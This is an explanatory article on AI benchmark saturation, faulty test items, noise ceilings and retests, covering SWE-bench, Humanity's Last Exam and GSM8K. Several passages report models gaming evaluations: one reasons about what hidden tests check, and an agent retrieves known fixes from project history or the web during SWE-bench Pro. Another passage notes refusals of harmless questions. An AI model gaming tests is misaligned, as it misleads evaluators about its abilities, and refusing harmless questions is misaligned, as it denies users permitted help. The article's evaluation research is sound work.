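The same two scores count as highly saturated on a small test but not on a large one. This is reasonable, because a longer test can detect smaller differences. But larger tests would then have had a lower index even if their leaders were just as far apart as those on smaller tests, so the correlation between test size and saturation is not independent evidence that large tests last longer.

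### Design choices that might delay saturation

Akhtar and colleagues also recorded how each benchmark was made. Expert-written benchmarks were less saturated than crowdsourced ones of similar age, and a few, such as the puzzle test ARC-AGI, continued to separate the leading models for years. But crowdsourced benchmarks were generally older, and the team treats age as a possible confounder. Expert-written benchmarks can also saturate. GPQA Diamond, which experts wrote, came out in November 2023. The top five scores that Akhtar and colleagues list for it range from 82.9% to 87.7%, which gives a saturation index of at least 0.8.

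Answer format made no clear difference to saturation. The sample had 28 benchmarks with closed answers, such as multiple choice, and 31 with open ones, and the two groups were of similar age. A strong model can reach the top of either kind. Models can guess closed answers but not open ones, but guessing mostly affects scores at the bottom of the scale.

Multilingual benchmarks looked more durable than English-only ones, but they were 16 months younger on average. Heavily cited benchmarks looked more saturated, but this link also lost significance once the team controlled for age, leaving a correlation of 0.22. With 60 benchmarks, that result is compatible with anything from no relationship to a correlation of about 0.45, so popularity may still matter.

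Two-thirds of the benchmarks had known faults, such as wrong answers or leaked questions. These benchmarks were more often saturated and also older. The EvalEval Coalition (2026), the research group that ran the survey, considers saturation on a faulty benchmark the worst case, because people may believe a question about what models can do has been settled.

Some benchmark makers keep their questions secret to keep them out of training data. The most widely repeated result, from Akhtar and colleagues, is that these private benchmarks were about as saturated as public ones. They write in their abstract that hiding test data "shows no protective effect", and they advise benchmark makers not to rely on secrecy alone.

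The comparison included very few private benchmarks. Akhtar and colleagues count four in the current version of their paper, against 56 public ones, and counted eight in a conference copy from June 2026. Overall, 29 of the 60 benchmarks were saturated, so four drawn at random would all be unsaturated about 6% of the time. By this simple calculation, the result would have missed the usual 5% standard of significance even if none of the four private benchmarks had been saturated.

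The survey is too small to show that keeping test questions secret makes no difference. The advice may still be right, though, because secrecy doesn't stop models from tying on questions that are too easy for them.

### Neighbours on SWE-bench Verified

Both surveys used total scores, but some leaderboards also publish results for each item, which makes paired tests possible. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Coding Agents Have Converged*, ran paired tests on results from SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real problem reports from open-source projects. An AI agent writes a fix for each report, and the project's own software tests check whether the fix works.

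When Liu and colleagues downloaded the results in July 2026, the leaderboard had 134 entries. The top two had each solved 396 tasks, or 79.2%. They had both solved 378 tasks and both failed 86, and each had solved 18 that the other had missed. The top ten had 285 successes and 51 failures in common, so only the other 164 tasks, about a third of the benchmark, could separate any of them.

The team applied McNemar's test to each pair of adjacent entries in the top thirty, and none of the 29 pairs differed significantly. Even in the most uneven pair, chance alone would produce a split at least that uneven more than half the time. Entries two to five places apart did not differ significantly either.

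A benchmark of 500 tasks had almost no chance of separating neighbouring entries. The typical pair of neighbours had different results on 61 tasks and finished one task apart. To be significantly better, one entry would have to solve at least 39 of those 61 tasks, which is a lead of 17 tasks or 3.4 percentage points. The whole top thirty spans 8.8 points, so neighbours are about 0.3 points apart on average.

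As a check, Liu and colleagues ran the same test on other versions of SWE-bench. On the largest, with 2,294 tasks, it separated 14 of 23 neighbouring pairs. Scores there ranged from 0.2% to 52.6%, with a typical gap of 42 tasks between neighbours, and they conclude that the problem on Verified is that the leading entries have converged. On SWE-bench Lite, with 299 tasks, the test again separated none of 29 pairs, although the top ten averaged only 54.3% and the top thirty spanned 21 points. A crowded leaderboard and a benchmark with few tasks are enough to make neighbours inseparable, even when scores are far from the ceiling.

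McNemar's test found significant differences in 194 of the 435 pairs among the top 30 entries, or in 41 after a strict correction for the number of comparisons. Liu and colleagues also grouped the entries by working down the list and starting a new group whenever an entry was significantly worse than the current group's leader. This produced groups of 8, 12 and 10 entries, or of 19 and 11 with the correction. The benchmark can therefore still sort strong agents into two or three rough classes, though exact ranks within a class mean very little.

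Reliability followed a similar pattern, at 0.994 across all 134 entries and 0.475 across the top ten. A conventional standard for decisions about individuals is 0.9. By the formula relating a test's length to its reliability, raising the top-ten figure to that level would take a benchmark about ten times as long, or about 5,000 similar tasks.

These results do not show that the leading models are equal, as Liu and colleagues acknowledge, and they set no margin for equivalence. With the two-point margin that Singh used for compressed models, the top two would just count as equivalent, because the 90% confidence interval for the difference between them extends 1.97 points in each direction. A typical pair of neighbouring models, with 61 disagreements, would not meet that standard.

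### A plateau below the ceiling?

It is not clear that SWE-bench Verified is fully saturated. The best single score was 79.2%, although 449 of the tasks (89.8%) were each solved by at least one of the top ten agents. Bulut (2026), in *Model or Scaffold?*, analysed 166 entries in November 2026 and found only 27 tasks that none had solved.

Some of that room may not be real, since an agent can pass a task's tests by luck or with a fix that is wrong in ways the tests miss. Audits have also found tests that reject correct fixes. But difficulty ratings, which human annotators made before any of these agents existed, suggest that faulty tests are not the main reason for the failures. Annotators rated 49% of the 285 tasks that all of the top ten solved as taking under 15 minutes. Of the 51 tasks that none solved, they rated only 14% as taking under 15 minutes and 33% as taking over an hour. About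 seven of the unsolved tasks were therefore rated as quick, and these are worth rechecking.

The record may also be flat because developers have lost interest in the benchmark. OpenAI has stopped using it, partly because of the faulty tests, and a leaderboard that depends on voluntary entries can go flat when developers of stronger systems stop submitting results.

### Models and the software around them

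Each entry on SWE-bench Verified combines a model with a scaffold, the software that gives the model tools, instructions and further attempts. Liu and colleagues found that nine scaffolds using Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved between 168 and 317 tasks. This range of 29.8 percentage points for a single model is more than three times the spread of the top thirty entries. Repeat entries with the same model and scaffold, submitted on different dates, typically differed by 5.4 points, while the top eight entries are within 2.8 points of one another.

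Bulut used item response theory to estimate how much of the variation in ability was due to the model and how much to the scaffold. Across all 166 entries, the model accounted for 53% of the variance and the scaffold for 38%, with the rest due to the particular combination. But 93 of the 111 models appeared in only one scaffold, so there was little basis for separating the two effects. In a group of 35 entries where each model had run in several scaffolds and each scaffold with several models, the model's share was 81% and the scaffold's 14%. That group was small, and the interval for the model's share runs from 54% to 93%.

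A weaker model with a better scaffold can therefore tie with a stronger model, and you can't tell this from the total score. Thirty-nine of the entries use the same scaffold, mini-swe-agent, so comparing those entries would come closer to comparing the models themselves.

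## Checks of test questions: how high a score can go

A leaderboard shows where scores stopped rising, but not whether the remaining questions can be answered. One question in SVAMP, a set of school arithmetic problems, describes 14 bags of cookies and asks how many bags there are, but its answer key gives 2. A high-school mathematics question in MMLU asks about a curve defined by a pair of equations but omits the equations. Careful reasoning won't reliably earn the point on questions like these.

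Faulty questions put a benchmark's ceiling below 100%. This limit is called a noise ceiling, and auditors have to check the questions to find it.

### How auditors find faulty items

The oldest method is to have experts answer the questions again and compare their answers with the key. In 2021 Northcutt and colleagues found errors in many widely used machine learning benchmarks and showed that these errors can lead people to pick the weaker of two models. In 2024 Gema and colleagues published MMLU-Redux, a subset of MMLU questions that 14 experts had rechecked by hand.

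Expert checking is slow, and experts also make mistakes. In *Do Large Language Model Benchmarks Test Reliability?*, Vendrow, Vendrow and colleagues (2025) checked 100 mathematics questions that were also checked for MMLU-Redux. The two checks disagreed on one question, where an MMLU-Redux expert had accidentally replaced a correct answer with a wrong one.

Vendrow and colleagues gave each question to several leading language models and inspected by hand every question that at least one model got wrong according to the answer key. Strong models often give a different answer from the key when the key is wrong, and they tend to give different answers from one another when a question is ambiguous. This method leaves far fewer questions to read, but it misses any faulty question on which all the models give the expected answer, so the number of faults it finds is a minimum.

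Outsiders can do this kind of check only if evaluators publish results for each question, as *AI Evaluation Should Require Standardized Item-Level Data Releases* recommends.

Coding benchmarks usually have hidden software tests instead of an answer key, so auditors can run those tests on a solution they know to be correct, such as the original human fix. If that fix fails, either the task or the computer set-up is broken. Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* reports the research group's own runs of the benchmark, which use only the 484 of the 500 tasks that the group could validate on its systems.

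A task can pass this check and still be unfair, because developers usually write the tests for a particular fix. The tests accept that fix but may reject a different one that works equally well. To find out whether they do, auditors have to read the tests and try other correct solutions.

### What faulty items do to a comparison

Faulty items lower both models' scores and make the gap between them harder to detect. In the earlier example, two models score 98.2% and 99.3% on 500 easy items. If 3% of the items (15) are faulty and both models miss them all, each score is multiplied by 0.97.

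| | No faulty items | 15 faulty items |
|---|---|---|
| Score of the weaker model | 98.2% | 95.3% |
| Score of the stronger model | 99.3% | 96.4% |
| Gap, in percentage points | 1.1 | 1.1 |
| Gap in standard errors, scores treated as independent | 1.6 | 0.9 |
| Gap in standard errors, compared item by item | 1.6 | 1.6 |

Including the 15 faulty items hardly changes the gap, but it raises the gap's standard error from 0.7 to 1.3 points. The formula for the standard error depends only on the score, so it gives a larger error for a model that scores 95% than for one that scores 98%. It counts the misses on the faulty items as chance errors, although both models were certain to miss them.

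Comparing the models item by item removes this loss, because a faulty item that both models miss doesn't count, like any other item on which they agree. The remaining 485 sound items are almost as good as 500, but still too few to show that the models differ.

This remedy depends on both models missing the faulty items. Suppose the weaker model learned the expected answers to eight of them from its training data. Its score rises by 1.6 points to 96.9%, which puts it ahead of the stronger model. An item-by-item comparison would count those eight items in the weaker model's favour.

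### SWE-bench Verified

OpenAI created SWE-bench Verified in 2024 by auditing the original SWE-bench. Three software engineers reviewed each of 1,699 tasks, and OpenAI kept 500 that seemed sound. By early 2026 progress had slowed, with the record score rising only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months, and OpenAI checked the tasks again.

OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit of the 138 tasks that the company's o3 model did not solve consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each task, and another team rechecked any fault they reported. The reviewers found serious faults in 82 of the 138 tasks (59.4%).

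Most of the faulty tasks, 49 by the published percentages, had tests that required details the task never specified. In one, the tests import a function called `get_annotation`, which the problem description never mentions, so a working solution fails if its function has a different name. Another 26 tasks had tests for features that the description left out. For example, one description covers a single bug in a mathematics library, but the tests check fixes for three.

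The figure of 59.4% applies only to tasks that o3 struggled with, not to the whole benchmark. If the other 362 tasks are sound, as o3's consistent success on them suggests, 82 of the 500 tasks are faulty, or 16.4%. The highest possible score is then about 84%, only three points above the record of 80.9%, so models had much less room to improve than it seemed.

Faulty tests can also make scores too high. For *Many SWE-bench passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026), the evaluator METR showed AI-written fixes to people who maintain the software projects. The maintainers would have rejected roughly half of the fixes that passed the benchmark's tests, even after METR allowed for inconsistency in their decisions. METR does not treat this result as a basic limit on what the agents can do, because maintainers require more of a fix than passing the tests, and the agents had no chance to respond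 to feedback as a human developer would. But two agents with the same score may still differ in how much of their work is usable.

### SWE-bench Pro

When OpenAI abandoned SWE-bench Verified in February 2026, it recommended SWE-bench Pro, a newer and harder benchmark. The top score on its 731 public tasks rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. In July, OpenAI published an audit of this benchmark too and withdrew the recommendation.

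OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* explains the method. An automated filter read the instructions, the tests and the models' attempts, and flagged 286 tasks as possibly broken. AI agents with access to the code then investigated each flagged task several times, and a researcher made the final decision. Separately, five experienced engineers judged each flagged task. The agents and researcher found 200 broken tasks (27.4% of the benchmark), and the engineers found 249 (34.1%). Overall, OpenAI estimates that about 30% of the benchmark's tasks are broken.

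Subtracting the share of broken tasks from 100% gives a noise ceiling near 70%. This is probably a little low, because some broken tasks have tests so lax that an incomplete fix can pass, and these do not stop a good model from scoring. The agent review put 4.1% of the benchmark in this category, and the engineers put 9.4%. Without these tasks, about 23% to 25% of the benchmark has faults that could block a correct solution, so the ceiling is around 75% to 77%.

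A contributor to the online discussion *SWE-bench Pro is even worse* reports a similar result from an independent audit of the entire set, with 15% to 24% of the tasks found unsolvable. That would put the highest possible score between 76% and 85%. OpenAI's engineers looked only at tasks that the filter had flagged, so other faulty tasks may remain undetected.

### Scores above the ceiling

The top score on SWE-bench Pro, 80.3% (587 tasks), is higher than either version of OpenAI's ceiling. If 249 tasks are broken, only 482 are sound, so the leading model must have passed at least 105 broken ones. With the lower count of 200 broken tasks, it must still have passed at least 56 of them.

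A score above the noise ceiling is a warning sign, because the extra points come from items on which good work should not have been enough. The model may have learned the test's mistakes. For example, if its training data included the original fixes, it may know which function name the tests require, even though the task doesn't specify it.

OpenAI saw signs of this on SWE-bench Verified. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that the audit had judged almost impossible. They are worth 6.2 points, about as much as the record had risen in six months. One task requires an `edit_only` parameter, which the description doesn't clearly ask for. In its reasoning, GPT-5.2 wrote that the Django web framework had added a parameter of that name around version 4.1 and that the hidden tests would probably check for the new behaviour.

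The public leaderboard also contains solutions to faulty tasks. In Liu and colleagues' data, the top ten agents together solved 449 tasks. The audit leaves only 418 sound ones, so at least 31 of the faulty tasks had been within reach of one agent or another. (That this matches GPT-5.2's total is a coincidence.)

An agent may also look up the answer during the test. Hyrax (2026), a company blog, relays an analysis by Cursor, which makes AI coding tools. Cursor found that Opus 4.8 Max had retrieved the fix from the project's history or the web in 63% of its successful attempts on SWE-bench Pro. When Cursor blocked both sources, the model's score fell from 87.1% to 73.0%, below the 75% to 77% that the audit suggests is possible. Attempts with retrieved fixes made up about 55 points of the original score, but blocking the sources lowered it by only 14. The model could evidently pass most of those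 tasks without looking anything up, either by solving them or by remembering the fix.

A model can also exceed the ceiling for innocent reasons. Vendrow and colleagues found faults in 27 of 300 questions from GSM8K, a set of primary-school word problems, yet leading models were scoring about 95% on it. Many faulty questions are answerable in practice because a reader can guess what the writer meant. Similarly, a strong programmer may guess an unstated function name from the names in nearby code. Auditors can disagree about where such guesswork stops being reasonable, so little can be concluded from a score one or two points above an estimated ceiling, though a score ten points above it needs an explanation.

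Learned mistakes also raise any ceiling estimate based on the best observed score, such as Akhtar and colleagues' estimate.

### Humanity's Last Exam

Hard questions are difficult to check for the same reason they are difficult to answer. Humanity's Last Exam consists of 2,500 questions at the edge of expert knowledge, chosen because leading models had failed them. Its reviewers did not have to fully verify an answer if that would take more than five minutes.

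FutureHouse, which builds AI agents that search scientific literature, audited the 321 text-only chemistry and biology questions in Humanity's Last Exam. *About 30% of Humanity's Last Exam chemistry/biology answers are likely wrong* (Skarlinski, Laurent and colleagues, 2025) reports that published research directly contradicted 29% of the answers. According to *About accuracy in Humanity's Last Exam* (Ríos, 2025), the literature supported about half of the answers, and the remaining fifth depended on interpretation. One question asks for the rarest noble gas on Earth in 2002, and the exam's answer is oganesson, an artificial element of which scientists have made about five atoms. FutureHouse objected that oganesson may be neither a gas nor noble, and that researchers do not count it as terrestrial matter.

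The benchmark's makers, the Center for AI Safety, Scale AI and their contributors, report lower figures. *A benchmark of expert-level academic questions to assess AI capabilities* (2026) estimates that experts disagree with 15.4% of the answers overall. The makers had students from leading US universities solve a sample of 200 questions in full, then took each disputed answer back to its author until everyone agreed. For biology, chemistry and health, the figure was about 18%, or 25% if one dissenting reviewer was enough to reject a question. The 25% figure is close to FutureHouse's result.

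Much of the dispute is therefore about procedure. The makers argue that one reviewer can easily miss a decades-old paper that settles a question, and that some answers come from unpublished laboratory experience. Both points are fair, but an answer that only its author can confirm is a poor basis for marking a model wrong. Even the makers' own figure of 15.4% would put the ceiling on scores at about 85%.

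After FutureHouse released a cleaned set of chemistry and biology questions, a team at Alibaba checked the whole exam (Zhai, Wang and colleagues, 2026, *HLE-Verified*). The team combined expert review with eight attempts at each question by several strong models. They accepted 668 questions unchanged, repaired 1,143 and left 689 as uncertain. Many repairs changed only the worked solution, which has no effect on scores. The table shows how four of the tested models did on the text-only questions, and counts a question as "repaired" only if the question or its answer changed.

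| | All, before | All, after | Repaired, before | Repaired, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 40.4% | 48.2% | 19.0% | 48.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 39.0% | 46.8% | 20.0% | 50.2% |
| GPT-5.2 | 33.4% | 43.3% | 14.4% | 52.5% |
| Grok 4.1 | 19.9% | 29.0% | 8.3% | 43.1% |

The sizes of the gains imply that the repaired questions make up about 26% of the text-only set. Cleaning raised every score by eight to twelve points but did not change the models' overall order. On the repaired questions alone, Gemini 3 Pro led GPT-5.2 by 4.5 points before the repairs and trailed it by 3.6 points afterwards.

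The repaired questions were also much easier than the others for the weaker models. Grok 4.1 answered 43% of them correctly, compared with about 24% of the rest. This may be because the exam kept only questions that models failed. A model that answers an easy question correctly is marked wrong if the answer key is wrong, so this filter would let in easy questions with wrong keys. But Zhai and colleagues also used models to help check the repairs, which could have biased the new answers towards those that models tend to give. The results are consistent with either explanation.

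The models were very confident in many of the answers that the old key marked wrong. On the repaired questions, a measure of the gap between GPT-5.2's stated confidence and its accuracy fell from 63 to 28. Confident answers that contradict the key are therefore a good place for auditors to start.

### Real mistakes among the faulty items

Vendrow and colleagues checked whether the mistakes strong models still make on old tests are all due to faults in the tests. They took samples from 15 older benchmarks, corrected errors in the answer keys and removed badly written questions, so that a perfect score was possible. They call the revised sets platinum benchmarks.

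Faulty questions accounted for most of the models' errors on eight of the 14 text benchmarks. On SVAMP, the average number of errors per model fell from 18.8 to 4.3 after cleaning. But slightly more than half of the errors on GSM8K were genuine mistakes by the models, as were 90% of the errors on a test of what pronouns refer to. One question on that test was about someone who stirred coffee with a pen, and asked what "it" meant in "because it got full of ink". Several leading models wrongly chose the pen.

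Some of the real mistakes followed a pattern. When asked which of two events happened second, three models named the first event more than 85% of the time. An early version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet sometimes divided correctly, got a whole number, and then rounded it up anyway. It did this on 20% of problems whose answer was a prime number. Both patterns would be hard to notice on a benchmark where faulty questions produce most of the errors.

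These averages include small and weak models. The best model, OpenAI's o1, made two mistakes on the 274 cleaned GSM8K questions, far fewer than the 27 faulty questions in the original sample. For a model that good, the usual assumption about leftover errors is nearly correct. All the models date from January 2025 or earlier, and models from late 2026 may no longer make these particular mistakes.

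Cleaning also made it possible to tell some of the models apart. Across all 2,752 cleaned text questions, o1 made 13 mistakes and the November 2024 version of GPT-4o made 66, a gap of about six standard errors even with the scores treated as independent. On GSM8K alone, o1 made two mistakes and GPT-4o made seven, a difference that could be due to chance. The models had different weaknesses. Claude 3.5 Sonnet made three mistakes on the pronoun questions and o1 made five, but on high-school mathematics Claude 3.5 Sonnet made 21 and o1 made one.

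## Retests with new or altered questions

To find out whether models have memorised the answers to a test or mastered the task, researchers write new questions, keeping the task and difficulty as close to the original as they can, and test the same models again. Scores should fall if the models memorised the answers and stay about the same if they mastered the task. Matching the difficulty is the hard part, and it matters because harder questions also lower scores.

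### Rebuilding ImageNet

*Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* (Recht, Roelofs and colleagues, 2019) set the pattern for these experiments with two tests of image recognition, CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. Researchers had competed on both for almost ten years, often tuning their models against the same test images. Recht's team collected 2,000 new images for CIFAR-10 and 10,000 for ImageNet, using the original sources and labelling instructions.

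Every model scored lower on the new images, by 3 to 15 percentage points on CIFAR-10 and 11 to 14 on ImageNet. Recht and colleagues split the drop into three parts:

drop in score = adaptation to the old images + difference in difficulty + luck in sampling

Luck had too small an effect to matter, since a score on 10,000 images is accurate to within about one point. To separate adaptation from difficulty, the team compared earlier models with later ones. The later models' scores fell the least. If adaptation were the cause, they should have fallen the most, because developers of later models had had more chances to tune them to the old images. The best CIFAR-10 model fell from 98.4% to 95.5%, while one of the weakest neural networks fell from 88.5% to 77.5%. On average, each extra point on the old CIFAR-10 images went with 1.7 extra points on the new ones, and on ImageNet the figure was 1.1.

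Recht and colleagues concluded that the new images were harder. They built three versions of the new ImageNet test set from the same pool of correctly labelled images. The versions differed in how often workers had picked each image as an example of its class. Compared with the original test, average accuracy fell by 11.8 percentage points on one version and 3.2 on another, but rose by 2.1 on the third.

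Small choices about images can therefore move scores by 14 points, but this doesn't prove they caused the original drop. Workers had picked the images in the hardest version 73% of the time, about as often as the original images (71%). The case against adaptation rests mainly on the pattern across models, and Recht and colleagues concede that this pattern would not reveal adaptation that caused the same drop in every model's score.

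### A fresh copy of GSM8K

Contamination is a further risk with language models, because developers train them on text from the internet. Zhang, Da and colleagues (2024) looked for its effects on scores on GSM8K, the set of primary-school word problems, in *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic*. Human writers produced 1,205 new problems, called GSM1k, without help from any language model. The new problems matched GSM8K's mix of solution lengths and the size of its answers.

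The team then checked how closely GSM1k matched GSM8K. People shown four GSM8K problems and one GSM1k problem picked out the GSM1k problem 21.8% of the time, compared with 20% expected from guessing. Other annotators solved an average of 4.1 GSM8K problems in 15 minutes and 4.4 GSM1k problems in the same time. Two language models whose training data was older than GSM8K, and so could not have included it, did about equally well on both.

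Some later models scored lower on the new problems than on GSM8K, by as much as 8%. These included nearly every model in the Phi and Mistral families. Models that were more likely to reproduce GSM8K's text word for word tended to have larger drops, with a rank correlation of about 0.6. Memorisation probably explains some, but not all, of the inflation in GSM8K scores.

Even the models with inflated scores could do arithmetic. Phi-2's score dropped by 6% on the new problems, but it still solved more than half of them, about as many as a model 25 times its size.

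The leading models of 2024 from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic showed little or no drop. Their developers may have kept the test out of the training data more carefully, or the models may have been good enough to answer the questions without memorised answers. Zhang and colleagues lean towards the second explanation, because Mistral Large was the only Mistral model without signs of an inflated score, and it seems unlikely that the company cleaned the data for that model alone.

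The retest suggests that those leading models scored well through real skill rather than exposure to the questions, but it can't rule out inflation of a point or two. With about 1,200 questions on each test and a score of 95%, the measured drop has a standard error of about 0.9 points, so the experiment would usually miss an inflation of one point, which could be enough to change the order of models that all score above 95%. GSM1k may also be slightly easier than the original test, partly because its makers removed every problem on which two people disagreed about the answer, and this could hide a small drop.

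These results are also from mid-2024. Zhang and colleagues promised to publish the questions by June 2025, so GSM1k may no longer be new to models trained since then.

### Training for the test

A student can do well in an exam because she has seen the questions or because she has spent a month practising on old ones. In *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence*, Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt (2024) studied the equivalent of practising for AI models, which they call training on the test task and do not regard as cheating. For example, a developer who knows that buyers will look at MMLU scores can add many multiple-choice questions to the training data without including any from MMLU.

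New questions cannot reveal this kind of preparation, since a well-drilled student also does well on next year's exam. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues instead gave every model the same preparation by fine-tuning it (training it a little further) on the same set of task examples before testing it.

Before this step, newer models seemed to get more out of their training, with higher MMLU scores than older models for the same amount of computing. After it, Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues found that a single curve relating computing to accuracy fitted both generations. Much of the apparent progress at a given amount of computing had come from familiarity with the task. (Newer models also tend to use more computing, and the result does not count against gains from that.)

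Small models often score no better than guessing, and accuracy then seems to jump at some larger size. After all the models received the same extra training, accuracy on MMLU began to rise at much smaller sizes, and Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues report that most such jumps disappeared. The three small versions of GPT-3 that tied at about 25% on MMLU may therefore have differed in knowledge but had too little training on the format for their scores to reflect it.

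If two models both score 90% on a benchmark and one had far more practice, the other would probably do better on tasks that neither was trained for. Practice differs from leaked answers, which make a score misleading even as a measure of the task itself. A model that has practiced can really do the task, but its score is a worse guide to anything broader, including whether two models are equally capable. To correct for differences in practice, researchers need to be able to fine-tune every model in the comparison, which is often impossible with the leading commercial models.

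### Whether rankings survive when scores do not

Moritz Hardt, one of the three researchers on that work, has written a book on benchmarks. In Quanta Magazine's *He Wants AI Benchmarking To Be a Science, Not a Dark Art* (2026), he calls them "the mistake that made machine learning". He thinks a benchmark can rank models correctly even when its scores are inaccurate. On ImageNet, for example, a score of 83% did not mean that a model would recognise 83% of similar new images, but a model that beat another on the old images nearly always beat it on the new ones.

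Researchers normally trained competing ImageNet models on the same images, whereas developers of language models each choose their own training data. Hardt's own work with Dominguez-Olmedo and Dorner implies that unequal training on the kind of task being tested can distort rankings as well as scores, so his argument is strongest when the models have had similar training.

The old ranking predicts the new one much less well when the top models are nearly tied. In the study by Recht and colleagues, the leading ImageNet model scored 82.9% on the old images and the fourth-place model scored 82.5%. On the new images both scored 72.2% after rounding, but the unrounded scores put the former leader third and the former fourth-place model first. AlexNet, which scored 56.5% on the old images, ranked 64th both times.

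A very high correlation between two rankings can hide a complete reordering of the top models. Reversing the top five in a list of 65 models still leaves a rank correlation of 0.999 between the two lists, because almost all of the correlation comes from models that are far apart. A stable ranking is therefore good evidence that the leading group is better than the models well below it, but it gives hardly any information about the order within that group, which is what a saturated benchmark leaves unsettled.

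### Humanity's First Exam

*Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026), which Google DeepMind released in November 2026, retests current models by repeating simple questions with slight changes. It has 136 families of four questions, each made up of an original and three variants that change names, word order or layout but need the same reasoning. One question shows a picture of coffee mugs, and the model must count those in front that have no steam rising from them. In another, it must give the colour of the third letter of each word in a neon sign.

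Each of 18 models answered every question six times. Kelly and colleagues then estimated the chance that a model would answer a question correctly four times out of four. If c of the six answers are right, this is the number of ways to choose four right answers divided by the number of ways to choose any four:

chance of four out of four = C(c, 4) / C(6, 4)

A question with six right answers gets 100%, one with five gets 33% and one with four gets 7%. Multiplying the percentages for a family's four questions gives the chance of getting all 16 attempts right. One wrong answer out of 24 cuts a family's result from 100% to 33%.

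The table shows five of the models at their highest tested reasoning effort. The last column, calculated from the single-attempt scores, shows what the result would have been if each model's mistakes had fallen at random.

| | One attempt | All 16 attempts in a family | All 16, if mistakes were random |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 97.8% | 92.4% | 70% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 96.8% | 85.8% | 59% |
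| GPT-6 Astra | 96.8% | 83.4% | 59% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 95.6% | 80.5% | 49% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 91.2% | 63.0% | 23% |

The stricter standard widens the gaps between the models' scores. GPT-6.2 Astra's lead over Claude Opus 5.5 grows from 6.6 points to 29.4, and about four of those 29.4 points come from Claude's refusals to answer harmless questions. Much of the widening is an arithmetic effect of the stricter standard, and the margins of error widen too, but the standard does distinguish the models somewhat better. Calculated from the published intervals, with the scores treated as independent, GPT-6.2 Astra's lead over Gemini 4 Neon rises from 0.9 standard errors to 1.8, just short of the usual threshold for statistical significance.

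The extra separation comes from a different quality, consistency. GPT-6.2 Astra nearly always got a question right every time or wrong every time, whereas models just below it more often had mixed results on the same question. Across all the models, about half of the shortfall came from questions that a model failed on all six attempts, and the rest from questions it failed only sometimes.

The order also depends on the settings. At low reasoning effort, Gemini 4 Neon got all 16 attempts right 86.8% of the time and GPT-6.2 Astra only 74.3%. (Low effort meant very different things for the two, an average of 787 tokens of reasoning for Gemini and 14 for GPT.)

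Kelly and colleagues conclude that models rarely lack the ability to do these tasks and mostly fail to use it reliably. Their evidence is that the top 11 models solved at least one question in every family. That is a lenient standard, since one success in 16 attempts is enough and some questions have only a few plausible answers. The conclusion is also hard to reconcile with the questions that models failed every time.

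The failure rates do not apply to ordinary questions, because the team kept an original question only if at least one of five models failed it at least once in four attempts, and chose the variants in a similar way. Most of the 18 models came out after the team had finished collecting questions, so it did not choose the questions to defeat those models. But models tend to share weaknesses, so the selection could still have raised their failure rates.

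People answered 90.8% of the original questions correctly on a single attempt, even after the team had dropped every question that fewer than three of four people solved. The team did not test people on the variants or ask them to answer repeatedly, so there is no human score to compare with 92.4%.

Small changes also affected difficulty in ways people had not foreseen. In one family of four questions, 15 of the 18 models failed the same variant, and 78 of the 108 attempts at it were wrong. The other three questions had only 11 wrong answers in total, although reviewers had checked that all four needed the same reasoning. Recht and colleagues saw something similar with CIFAR-10, where the new images were harder for models but not noticeably harder for people. Matching two sets of questions by human judgement, as was largely done for GSM1k, doesn't guarantee that they are equally hard for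 a model.

### Does consistency come with mastery?

Ashury-Tahan, Gera and colleagues (2026), in *Robustness as an Emergent Property of Task Performance*, argue that models become more robust on a task as they get better at it. They took 100 questions from each of six benchmarks, whose tasks ranged from judging whether a film review is positive to answering the graduate-level science questions in GPQA. Nine models answered each question in 24 different set-ups, with changes such as new wording, different worked examples or a string of random characters. A model counted as robust on a question only if it gave the same answer all 24 times.

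Models were far more robust on the tasks they did well, and accuracy accounted for 92.4% of the variation in robustness across models and benchmarks. On the film reviews, every model scored between 95% and 97% and gave the same answer in every set-up for 81% to 94% of the reviews. If mistakes at that accuracy had been random, the models would have given the same answer in every set-up for only 33% to 54% of the reviews.

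Ashury-Tahan and colleagues found few cases where a model did well on the original wording of a question and badly on the paraphrases. This supports the view that a high score reflects mastery, because a model that had memorised only the exact wording should have done worse on the paraphrases. But a model that has memorised an answer together with the meaning of its question can give that answer however the question is worded. Robustness also measures whether a model's answers agree, not whether they are correct, so a model that gives the same wrong answer 24 times counts as robust.

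Humanity's First Exam agrees with these results on the main point, although it seems to contradict them. In both studies, models that score well make most of their mistakes on a few questions and are steady on the rest. In Humanity's First Exam, GPT-6.2 Astra got all 16 attempts right in 92.4% of cases, compared with the 70% expected if its mistakes were random. The worst results in that exam come mainly from questions with pictures, which accounted for about three-quarters of the wrong answers. On text-only question families, the top nine models got all 16 attempts right 83% to 97% of the time.

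Researchers disagree about how consistent models need to be. Ashury-Tahan and colleagues consider models reliable enough to use on the older, easier tasks, and suggest that researchers can spend less effort on measuring robustness. Kelly and colleagues want models to succeed every time, and cite work by Rabanser and colleagues (2026) in which the consistency of AI agents improved more slowly than their accuracy. On film reviews, models gave the same verdict in every set-up for 81% to 94% of reviews, so between 6 and 19 in every hundred got a different verdict in at least one. That much inconsistency would matter when sorting medical records, though it may not when sorting reviews.

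Models with nearly the same accuracy can also differ in consistency. Two open-weight models from OpenAI, gpt-oss-120b and gpt-oss-20b, scored within one point of each other on BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no reading questions, but the larger model was robust on 78% of the questions and the smaller on 56%. Not all tied models differ this way. In a separate set of results on reading tables, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Flash both scored 43%, and their robustness scores were 56% and 57%. Ashury-Tahan and colleagues tested no closed commercial models in their own experiment and made only light changes to the questions, so the leading models of late 2026 could behave differently.

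### When new questions give the same tie

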